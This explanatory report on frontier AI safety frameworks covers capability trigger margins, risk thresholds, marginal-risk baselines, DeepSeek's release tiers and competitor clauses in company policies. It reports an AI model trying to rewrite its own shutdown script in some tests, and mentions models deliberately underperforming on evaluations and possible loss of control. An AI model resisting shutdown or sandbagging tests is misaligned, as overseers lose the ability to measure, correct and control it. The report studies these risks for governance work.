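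Safeguard tests have errors too. Suppose the required level is 90% and the safeguards stop 92 of 100 simulated attackers. The standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so the lower end of a one-sided 95% range is about 87.5%. That is below 90%, so the developer has not shown that it meets the requirement. If the safeguards stopped 920 of 1,000 simulated attackers, the lower end would be about 90.6%, which is enough. The developer also has to allow the simulated attackers as many attempts as real ones would make, because a group that fails once can try again.

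### How far below the danger point to set the trigger

Suppose danger begins at a true score of 70 and results vary around a model's true score with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 5% of results will be more than 1.645 standard deviations too low. To have a 95% chance of catching a model whose true score is 70, the developer sets the trigger at:

70 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 61.8

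The calculation is one-sided because only results that are too low let a dangerous model through.

A model can also improve between tests through further training or better tools. If scores rise by 2 points a month and the developer tests every three months, it has to subtract another 6 points:

61.8 − 3 × 2 = 55.8

A model whose true score will reach 70 just before the next test has a true score of 64 now and a 95% chance of scoring at least 55.8. The next table shows the chance that a model sets off each trigger.

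| True score | Trigger at 70 | Trigger at 61.8 | Trigger at 55.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Almost 0% | 1% | 12% |
| 60 | 2% | 36% | 80% |
| 64 | 12% | 67% | 95% |
| 70 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

With no margin, a model exactly at the danger point has an even chance of passing the test. With the full margin, a model with a true score of 60 sets off an alarm four times out of five, while still five months from the danger point. On average, the first alarm comes at a true score of about 58, six months before the danger point. During that time, the developer pays for safeguards it doesn't yet need, and the model may refuse legitimate questions from students and vaccine researchers. The drawbacks are much greater if the alarm stops a release than if it leads to more testing.

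However, repeating a test until the model passes can undo the margin. A model with a true score of 64 has a 5% chance of falling below the trigger on one test, but a 40% chance of falling below it at least once in ten independent tests. The developer should instead average all the results and recalculate the margin. Averaging four independent tests halves the standard deviation to 2.5 points. If the developer also tests every month, the trigger rises to about 63.9, which prevents many false alarms without increasing the number of dangerous models that pass.

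Choosing 95% is a decision about how much risk to accept. If developers test 20 models that are all just reaching the danger point, they should expect to miss one. A 99% margin would lower the trigger by another 3.4 points, and even that may be too little where a miss could lead to a pandemic.

The calculation also assumes that the experts placed the danger point correctly. If their estimate of 70 has a standard deviation of 5 points, independent of the test's error, the combined standard deviation is about 7.1 and the trigger falls from 55.8 to 52.4.

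The problem is more serious when a test consistently gives scores that are too low because the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. If results are 6 points too low on average, the chance of missing a model with a true score of 64 rises from 5% to 33%, and repeating the test won't reveal the mistake. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities. Testers would try as hard as real attackers would and give the model extra computing power while it works.

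Abilities also don't always grow steadily. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at least every time effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows whether a 1.5-fold increase could push a model past a dangerous threshold. A 15-point jump between tests would far exceed the 6 points allowed in the example. Campos and colleagues want developers to schedule tests both by growth in compute and at fixed intervals, because users can improve a model with new tools even after its developer stops training it.

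### Acting without proof: Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The company had ruled this out for earlier models but said it could no longer do so.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared what these people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. The threshold did not quantify "significantly", and the Forum notes that all its members' biological thresholds rely on a similar word.

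Under Anthropic's policy, inconclusive results were a reason for caution. According to a passage that Collman and colleagues quote, the company could keep a model on the lower standard, ASL-2, only if it made a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold. It could not do that for Opus 4. This requirement works like a margin of safety, because a model moves to stronger safeguards before anyone has proved it dangerous. OpenAI similarly tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra before designating it Critical.

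This approach lets a company act on incomplete evidence, but an outsider cannot tell how much doubt is enough to trigger action. Collman and colleagues note that "cannot rule out" in Google's framework might mean a specific level of confidence or any chance above zero. A company that used the second meaning would have to apply its strictest safeguards to every model. Anthropic's decision was also relatively easy, since it could add the safeguards and still release Opus 4. Its policy would have been harder to follow if the same doubt had required it to cancel the release.

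### How binding the limit should be

Koessler and colleagues would not treat a risk threshold as binding even when setting a capability threshold. A company could keep a capability threshold that it estimates allows too much risk if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is reasonable while estimates are so uncertain, but it also lets a company dismiss any estimate it dislikes.

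They suggest ways to limit that freedom. A company that exceeds the risk threshold could be required to run further tests, including some by outsiders, and to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. The company could also ask different assessors to estimate the risk at each stage of a biological attack, so that the final number is harder to steer. Campos and colleagues are stricter, since they describe the risk tolerance as a level that developers commit not to exceed.

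Experts have been divided on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule against deployment. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 of the 379 experts they invited in autumn 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and their average rating for such a rule was 0.00. They agreed much more on what a threshold should be like than on who should set it.

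| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainty | 1.38 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
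| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The weak support for numbers is at odds with the strong support for outside verification, because an inspector can check whether a model scored above 55.8 but can only give an opinion on whether its help was "significant". Participants also agreed, with an average of 1.23, that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply, so they may have been worried about false precision.

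People in the private sector were less keen on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, giving the idea an average rating of −0.08, compared with 0.70 among everyone else. Participants in all sectors saw why companies might resist or distort the process. They rated the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set 1.54, the second-highest rating in the survey.

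The results show what a selected group thought two years ago. Most invitees belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and only 116 people finished the survey. Schuett and colleagues also warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because they never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate.

### What twelve companies have written down

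Company frameworks leave out most of the conversion from a risk limit to a test result that triggers action. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which covered how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%.

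All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage). But Stelling and colleagues found no company that combines severity with probability, so all 12 lack the first step in converting a risk limit into a test result that triggers action.

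Companies' scores on the later steps are uneven. Eight companies scored 10% or less on numerical risk indicators, and none scored above 10% on numerical targets for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Anthropic received 100% for scheduling tests by both time and compute, and Naver received 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less on test scheduling, so nobody could calculate how much to subtract for improvement between those companies' tests.

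Companies could do much better by copying one another. A framework that combined the companies' best answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But it would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes the conversion from a risk limit to a test score. Better drafting alone won't close that gap, because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

The scores measure how closely each document follows one demanding framework, by Campos and colleagues, from which Stelling and colleagues took their criteria. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, which developed that framework and also helped write the one from G42, which came third with 24%. They disclose these ties and publish their reasoning for every score. They also note that they judged what companies promise, which may differ from what companies do. A company with careful but unpublished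 procedures would score badly. xAI got credit for promising to share test results, but then released Grok 4 without a report on the model. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

### Whether rough limits are better than none

Collman and colleagues think the frameworks imply more knowledge than developers have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI, published their essay in April 2025 as the view of the three named contributors. They examined five frameworks, including OpenAI's from 2023, but focused on Anthropic's and Google's.

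They mainly object that developers treat a model's test results as its actual abilities. They say that Google's alert threshold, for example, makes no allowance for a test that misses a dangerous ability. A model might also deliberately underperform. They add that a list of foreseeable dangers is a poor guide to the total risk, because it leaves out any the developer didn't foresee.

A margin of safety addresses only part of this. It covers random error, whose size developers can estimate by repeating the test. They have no similar way to estimate how far a model is hiding its abilities, or how many paths to harm their diagrams omit.

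The usual reply is that a rough limit is better than none. Koessler and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2024, before the essay appeared. They accept that people will struggle to agree on how much risk is tolerable, but point out that companies already decide how much to accept whenever they release a model. Without a stated limit, companies make that decision implicitly, and outsiders have nothing specific to challenge.

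Collman and colleagues want numbers too, even if they are guesses. They ask companies to publish the total risk they expect to create, the reliability of their safeguards, the chance that their tests miss something, and the risk they are willing to accept. They expect honest figures to show that companies should stop. Koessler and colleagues would instead let developers proceed, relying mainly on capability thresholds while the estimates improve. The two groups therefore disagree about what a developer should do when its estimate is very uncertain.

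The reply holds as long as developers use a rough limit mainly as a reason to add safeguards, but it is weaker if they treat a low score as proof of safety. In the laboratory example, a score of 50 is below the trigger of 55.8, but it does not measure whether the model could plan an attack and hire a skilled technician to carry it out. A developer that dropped its other precautions because of that score could be worse off than one with no limit.

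## Choosing the baseline from which added risk is measured

Whether a model stays within a limit of 20 additional expected deaths a year depends on the baseline. The laboratory example used the world just before the new model's release, when each of ten groups had a 1% chance of building a working biological weapon. A model with the same abilities and the same test score can exceed the limit if the baseline is different.

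### One model and four baselines

Suppose the new model raises each group's chance of success to 1.2%, which means 120 expected deaths a year. The table compares this risk with four baselines, using invented numbers.

| What the groups could use otherwise | Chance of success per group | Expected deaths a year | Deaths the new model adds | Result under a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 0.4% | 40 | 80 | Fails |
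| The tools of a fixed past year | 0.5% | 50 | 70 | Fails |
| The developer's previous model | 0.9% | 90 | 30 | Fails |
| The best model now available | 1% | 100 | 20 | Passes |

In this example, a rival's model is slightly better than the developer's previous one. If the developer's previous model were the best available, the last two rows would be the same.

The conference paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming 2023-level technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of company safety policies found that developers do not consistently specify which type they use.

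The two pre-AI baselines in the table can also lead to different estimates of added risk. A past-year baseline holds everything as it was that year, including the number of attackers. If ten more groups have formed since then for reasons unrelated to AI, a regulator who compares today's deaths with that year's would blame AI for the deaths those groups cause. A no-AI baseline keeps today's 20 groups and removes only the AI. This is fairer, but the regulator has to guess how many deaths there would be without AI.

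*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI analysis of company policies, lists human performance on specific tasks as another possible baseline. This compares ability rather than risk, so a model that falls short of an expert could still add a great deal of risk if the likely attackers have no expert to ask.

Anthropic's trials with human participants show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those working without it, just below the company's warning level of 2. With Opus 4 as the baseline, the ratio would have been about 1.08, a rough estimate found by dividing 1.97 by the earlier model's ratio of 1.82. If each later model also improved by 8%, the next one would exceed 2 against the original baseline, but no model would ever exceed 2 against its predecessor.

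### What developers compare with

Company frameworks contain both types of baseline.

| Framework | Baseline | Does it move as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Search engines and textbooks, without other advanced AI | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The tools available in 2021 | No |
| Google | A world without generative AI | No |
| Amazon, 2025 | Other publicly available research and tools | Yes |
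| Microsoft, 2025 | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Meta, 2025 | Any other way to carry out the same attack | Yes |

Developers such as Naver have mostly used their own previous models as the baseline for deciding when to test again. This is sensible as long as the tests themselves compare the new model with something older than that baseline.

Meta's baseline is unusual because it shifts as rivals' models become more capable. Its framework, which METR still included in its December 2025 comparison, reserves the highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once a rival's model enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely. The first model to reach this level would therefore make it much harder for later models to qualify, even if they were more dangerous.

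The baseline can also determine whether a framework covers a risk. The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks especially valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If existing tools include last year's AI models, a company could drop a category of risk from its framework because those models had already increased it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that some companies' policies also let them weaken safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

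### Ten releases that each add 10%

Suppose a regulator lets each release add up to 10% to the risk that exists at the time. The background risk starts at 100 expected deaths a year, and each new model adds the full 10%.

| Release | Expected deaths a year before | Expected deaths a year after | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
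| Second | 110 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 121 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fifth | 146 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 236 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

All ten releases comply, and together they multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the regulator had kept the original 100 deaths as the baseline, the second release would have failed, because it raises the risk to 21% above that level.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Berkeley white paper, also warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the total risk from AI. It is most critical of developers that would justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises undetected across the industry.

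Part of the problem is that the limit is a percentage. Koessler and colleagues recommend expressing added risk as an absolute amount, because the same percentage increase means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. If each release could add ten deaths a year instead of 10%, ten releases would raise the total from 100 to 200 rather than 259. The total would grow steadily instead of exponentially, but still without limit.

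A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Suppose that after the tenth release a developer offers a safer model that would replace the most dangerous one on the market and cut the total from 259 deaths a year to 240. That total is still 140% above the original 100, so the model fails, although blocking it would mean 19 more deaths a year. The moving baseline would correctly allow it. A fixed baseline can also penalise the second developer because the first one's release used up the whole allowance.

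It therefore makes sense to measure added risk against both the present and a fixed earlier point. The first comparison shows what a release would change, and the second shows how much earlier decisions have already changed the risk. A developer that reports only the first leaves out what a regulator would need to notice that risk has grown over time.

### Models that replace one another and models that add up

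Marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, and Koessler and colleagues generally prefer it where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. Critics see it as an excuse. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the idea that developers need only feel bad about what they add to other people's danger. It compares AI developers to a hypothetical laboratory that does dangerous research on viruses, where poor security creates a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic.

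The laboratory example is a good one, but it doesn't show that marginal risk is the wrong measure. Suppose a second laboratory has the same poor security, and accidents at the two are independent. The chance that at least one causes a pandemic in a given month is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199

A correct calculation shows that the second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points of risk, almost as much as it would if it were the only one, so the first laboratory's risk does not excuse it.

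Marginal risk shrinks only when one source of danger can replace another. If a group planning an attack can already download a capable model, a second model of the same ability may add little, because the group would use one or the other. But if each model might escape human control on its own, the risks add up, as they do for the laboratories. Loss-of-control scenarios also have no baseline without AI, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes, so there is no existing risk to subtract.

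A developer that uses a moving baseline should therefore have to show that attackers would treat its model as a substitute for existing models. That is plausible for two chatbots with similar knowledge of chemistry. It is less plausible if the new model is cheaper, runs on an ordinary computer or works in languages that existing models handle badly, because it might reach people who would never have used those models.

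Even a fixed baseline misses risks that add up across companies if each developer applies it only to its own models. Only a limit on the combined risk from all developers' models would cover them.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that classifies each new model by comparing it with those already available. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers and four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In the policy, a "red line" is a level of danger the company considers unacceptable.

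| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest current open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a written internal record showing a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

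DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This matters because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be among the best at cyberattacks. When the company tests models intended for open-weight release, it also leaves out the filters that run on its own servers.

Those filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, tested a DeepSeek model about a week before the policy came out. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

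As the leading models improve, a model of a given ability moves down the tiers. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a cyber test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2. If the leaders reach 75 and 95 a year later, a model that scores 70 is L1, and DeepSeek can release its weights without a red-line analysis, even though the model is just as able to help an attacker as it was the year before.

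DeepSeek's own releases can also raise the baseline. If its committee approves the L2 model that scores 70, that model becomes the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek's next model can score 69 and count as L1. A rival could also raise the baseline by publishing a more dangerous model without any review.

DeepSeek could reply that once people can download a model that scores 75, one that scores 70 gives them little they don't already have. That is often true for ordinary misuse, but it depends on the two models being substitutes. The argument fails for loss of control, one of the policy's four areas. If the strongest open-weight model had already crossed a red line, a model scoring slightly lower might have crossed it too and would still be L1.

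The red lines could serve as a fixed limit for the upper two tiers if DeepSeek doesn't move them. DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. ChinaTechNews adds that the company sets no fixed numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. Each model card will explain which risks the company evaluated and why it published the model. That should help outsiders somewhat, but they would still have trouble telling whether a red line had moved between two releases.

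The reference models don't have to become more dangerous every year. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. If the strongest open-weight models were limited in the same way, the boundary of L1 would stay low in cybersecurity. Comparisons with closed models may be overly cautious, because DeepSeek can test a rival's closed model only through a service that may refuse dangerous requests. If those refusals make the rival look weaker than it is, more of DeepSeek's own models will count as L3.

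DeepSeek will have to test many of its reference models itself, because rivals often don't publish safety test results. Actualno cites a SemiAnalysis count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which only 3.6% had published results.

DeepSeek could fix the main weakness by adding a rule that any model above a fixed level of ability needs a red-line analysis, regardless of what other developers have already released.

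### Estimating the background risk of cybercrime

Setting a limit on added risk requires an estimate of the risk without the new model. For cyberattacks, researchers can start from total losses or build up an estimate from individual types of attack.

In 2026, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti made an estimate of the first kind, putting global damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided this figure among their ten types of attack. Many victims never report an attack, so any such estimate depends heavily on how researchers allow for unreported cases.

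Because the interval is so wide, a rule that lets a release add 10% to existing damage could allow anything from $10 billion to $100 billion. A limit in dollars, such as the $1 billion in California's law, doesn't depend on the estimated total. But nobody could verify compliance with either limit by subtracting one year's estimated total from the next. An extra $1 billion is 0.2% of the central estimate, too small to detect given the uncertainty. Even the ten releases in the earlier example would raise the central estimate only to about $1.3 trillion, not far above the top of the interval.

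Trends are easier to measure than levels if researchers use the same method every year. Suppose a survey always misses 60% of losses. If losses rise by half, the survey's figure will rise by half too. A regulator might therefore be able to detect accumulation without knowing the true total, although only after it has happened.

Recent losses also don't give a strictly pre-AI baseline, because some criminals were already using AI. If AI had contributed a tenth of the $500 billion, the baseline without it would be $450 billion, and using the full amount would undercount the effect researchers want to measure by $50 billion.

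*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead builds its baseline from separate scenarios, including phishing by the least capable group of attackers, theft of company data, and ransomware against small businesses. For each scenario, the researchers first estimate the risk assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI. They identify the steps of the attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and connect them in a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. They then repeat the estimate assuming that all the attackers in the scenario make full use of AI, and take the difference as the marginal risk.

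This method shows where AI helps, which a worldwide total cannot. But it compares two extremes, so it doesn't isolate what one release would add when many attackers already use AI. Errors also multiply along the chain. If analysts estimate the chances of passing three steps at 20%, 50% and 40%, they get an overall success rate of 4%. If each estimate is a quarter too high, the true rate is about 2%, and the baseline is nearly twice as large as it should be.

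*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts such estimates from base rates, meaning how often an event has happened in the past, and adds incident reports, case studies and experts' opinions. To test whether one cybersecurity expert was checking the numbers, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities he had to estimate, along with the reasons given for them, before sending them to him. If a reviewer accepts false figures, his approval of the others is weak evidence that they are right. More developers could use this check, since their baselines often depend on a few experts.

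### Why the biological baseline is weaker

Serious biological attacks are so rare that base rates give little guidance on their risk. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, are weak evidence about the chance of an attack that kills a million.

Even a long period without an attack leaves the background risk very uncertain. If 50 years pass without one and the risk is constant, the yearly chance of an attack could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. For an attack that would kill a million people, the background risk could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 60,000 expected deaths a year.

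Waiting for new data would not help much. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1%, the probability of seeing no attack in the next ten years would be 90%. If a release doubled the yearly chance to 2%, that probability would fall only to 82%. Ten years without an attack would be likely in both cases, so a regulator could not use them to show that the release was safe.

Developers measure part of the baseline in trials that compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. The Berkeley white paper notes that such studies usually compare the model's help with information from internet searches. These trials give a usable baseline for one task, such as writing a laboratory protocol, but they don't show how many people want to attempt an attack or how often such people fail for lack of materials.

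The comparison group is also getting harder to assemble. Search engines now show answers written by AI, so participants using one may get help from the technology the trial is supposed to exclude. To reproduce the tools of 2021, as OpenAI's framework requires, testers would have to block those answers and filter out AI-generated pages published since. If they didn't, the control group would improve every year and the measured uplift would shrink, even though the framework fixes the baseline at 2021.

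The white paper also recommends comparing a new model with other available language models to measure marginal risk, the risk its release would add, but warns against using this baseline to decide on open-weight releases. The two positions are compatible because a trial could give one group the new model, another the best existing model and a third no AI, and its organisers could report how the first group's results differed from those of each of the others.

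### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can keep people from using it freely, but only until an open-weight model has the same ability. This delay, called the open-weight lag, determines how quickly a baseline that includes open-weight models rises and how long safeguards on closed models remain useful.

Suppose a closed model's ability would add 200 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 20 with them. If an open-weight model matches the closed one after six months, the safeguards will have prevented 90 expected deaths. With a lag of 18 months, they will have prevented 270. A short lag therefore weakens the case for restricting the closed model, but it strengthens the case for reviewing open-weight releases, since those releases end the protection.

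A developer can misuse the lag to make its contribution look small by arguing that a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model in three months, so its own release brings the harm forward by only three months and adds 50 deaths instead of 200 a year. If several developers make this argument about one another, none accepts responsibility for the other deaths, and the rival's release may happen only because they all expected it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly in part because they expect their competitors to do so. DeepSeek's policy avoids this problem by comparing new models with existing models rather than expected ones.

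Researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by recording when a closed model first reaches a given score and when an open-weight model first matches it. If a closed model scores 80 in January and an open-weight model does so in September, the lag is eight months. But the lag on general tests may be misleading. An open-weight model could be a year behind in mathematics and only two months behind in finding software flaws, so a regulator concerned with cyberattacks would need the second figure. Users may also improve the open-weight model after its release, which would make the true lag shorter than the one first measured.

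DeepSeek's L2 tier covers the gap between the strongest open-weight model and the frontier, so it narrows as open-weight models catch up. If they caught up completely, L2 would disappear. A model at the frontier would then face the strictest conditions, while one just below it would count as L1 and need only the standard safety assessment.

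## Lowering safeguards because a competitor's are weaker

The developer of a closed model may wonder what its safeguards still achieve once people can get a dangerous ability from another company's model. Several companies have reserved the right to lower their safeguards in that situation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by Sophie Williams and four colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, examined these clauses in October 2025. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by then, and at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

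### Why a company might lower its safeguards

Suppose a developer's model could raise each of the ten weapon-building groups' chance of success from 1% to 3%, but its safeguards stop all ten from getting this help. Expected harm stays at 100 deaths a year. A competitor then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and every group uses it. Expected harm rises to 300 deaths a year whether or not the first developer keeps its safeguards, which still cost money and block some legitimate users.

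Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons of this kind. Anthropic wrote that lowering its safeguards would add little risk. OpenAI wrote that a rival's release would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk. No framework mentions a commercial motive, but Williams and colleagues point out that safeguards take time and money, so companies may worry that stricter ones put them at a disadvantage.

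### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained an exception for an "extreme emergency". The company might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments. It could not use the exception to match an ordinary competitor's lower standards.

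Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024 and kept the wider wording in May 2025. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

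Because the clause covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards before the rival's model existed. If the rival had then cancelled its release or added safeguards, Anthropic's model would have been the less protected one.

### Anthropic's commitments since version 3

Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it expects to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

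Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for models that help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The gap between what it recommends and what it plans is wider for models that could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. For these models, it recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. It plans to give its own models protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 ones, applied to more kinds of use.

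Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic needed an exception to fall below a standard it had promised to meet. It has less need of an exception now because it promises less. Anthropic describes the old policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did, but this description omits the competitor clause that the policy had included since 2024.

The new policy has an appendix of three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

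| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
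| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments covers the situation in the old clause, where a competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations it has not listed, but that leaves the decision open.

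The second commitment could easily stop applying, because a single careless competitor would free Anthropic from it even if all the others were as careful as Anthropic. Suppose five competitors have highly capable models, and each has an independent 90% chance of having strong safety measures. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For the commitment to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each competitor's measures.

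The rules on disclosure are stricter than before. They apply if Anthropic finds that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk from other developers' models. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it alone. These rules make it harder to lower standards quietly, but they don't limit how much risk the comparison can justify.

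Williams and colleagues mainly doubted whether a company can judge a competitor's model well enough. They finished their study before the February rewrite appeared, but the same doubt applies to the new commitments. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's 2023 framework had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025, in a revision that OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented as introducing stronger requirements for minimising risk. The clause covers a rival that develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards if it meets four conditions:

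1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to support that claim.

This is stricter than Anthropic's clause at the time, because the rival must already have acted and OpenAI must keep its safeguards above the rival's level. But OpenAI doesn't specify how far above. If a rival's safeguards stop 30% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 31% and still meet the third condition. Only its judgement under the first condition would limit the reduction.

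The four conditions seem to remain in force, since OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten framework by the end of November 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company described its new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the new framework will keep the conditions.

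### Google's view that some measures need everyone

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 and said instead that some measures lose much of their social value unless all relevant developers apply them.

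The September version also allows Google to lower its recommended security level if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This exception is narrower and better justified. A thief gains little by stealing Google's weights if equivalent weights are free to download. The justification is weaker if the other model is available only through its developer's servers, because the thief would still have to steal the weights from someone.

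Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they choose a baseline. A rival's release can then keep their own model from reaching a threshold, which would leave them with no required safeguards to lower.

### Three judgements about a rival

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to use such a clause has to make three judgements. The first is whether the rival's model has passed the capability threshold. Anthropic could not determine this even for its own Claude Opus 4. A rival's published results may be incomplete, come from tests that are not comparable, or exaggerate the model's performance. A company that overestimates the rival's model could lower its safeguards when no equally dangerous model is available.

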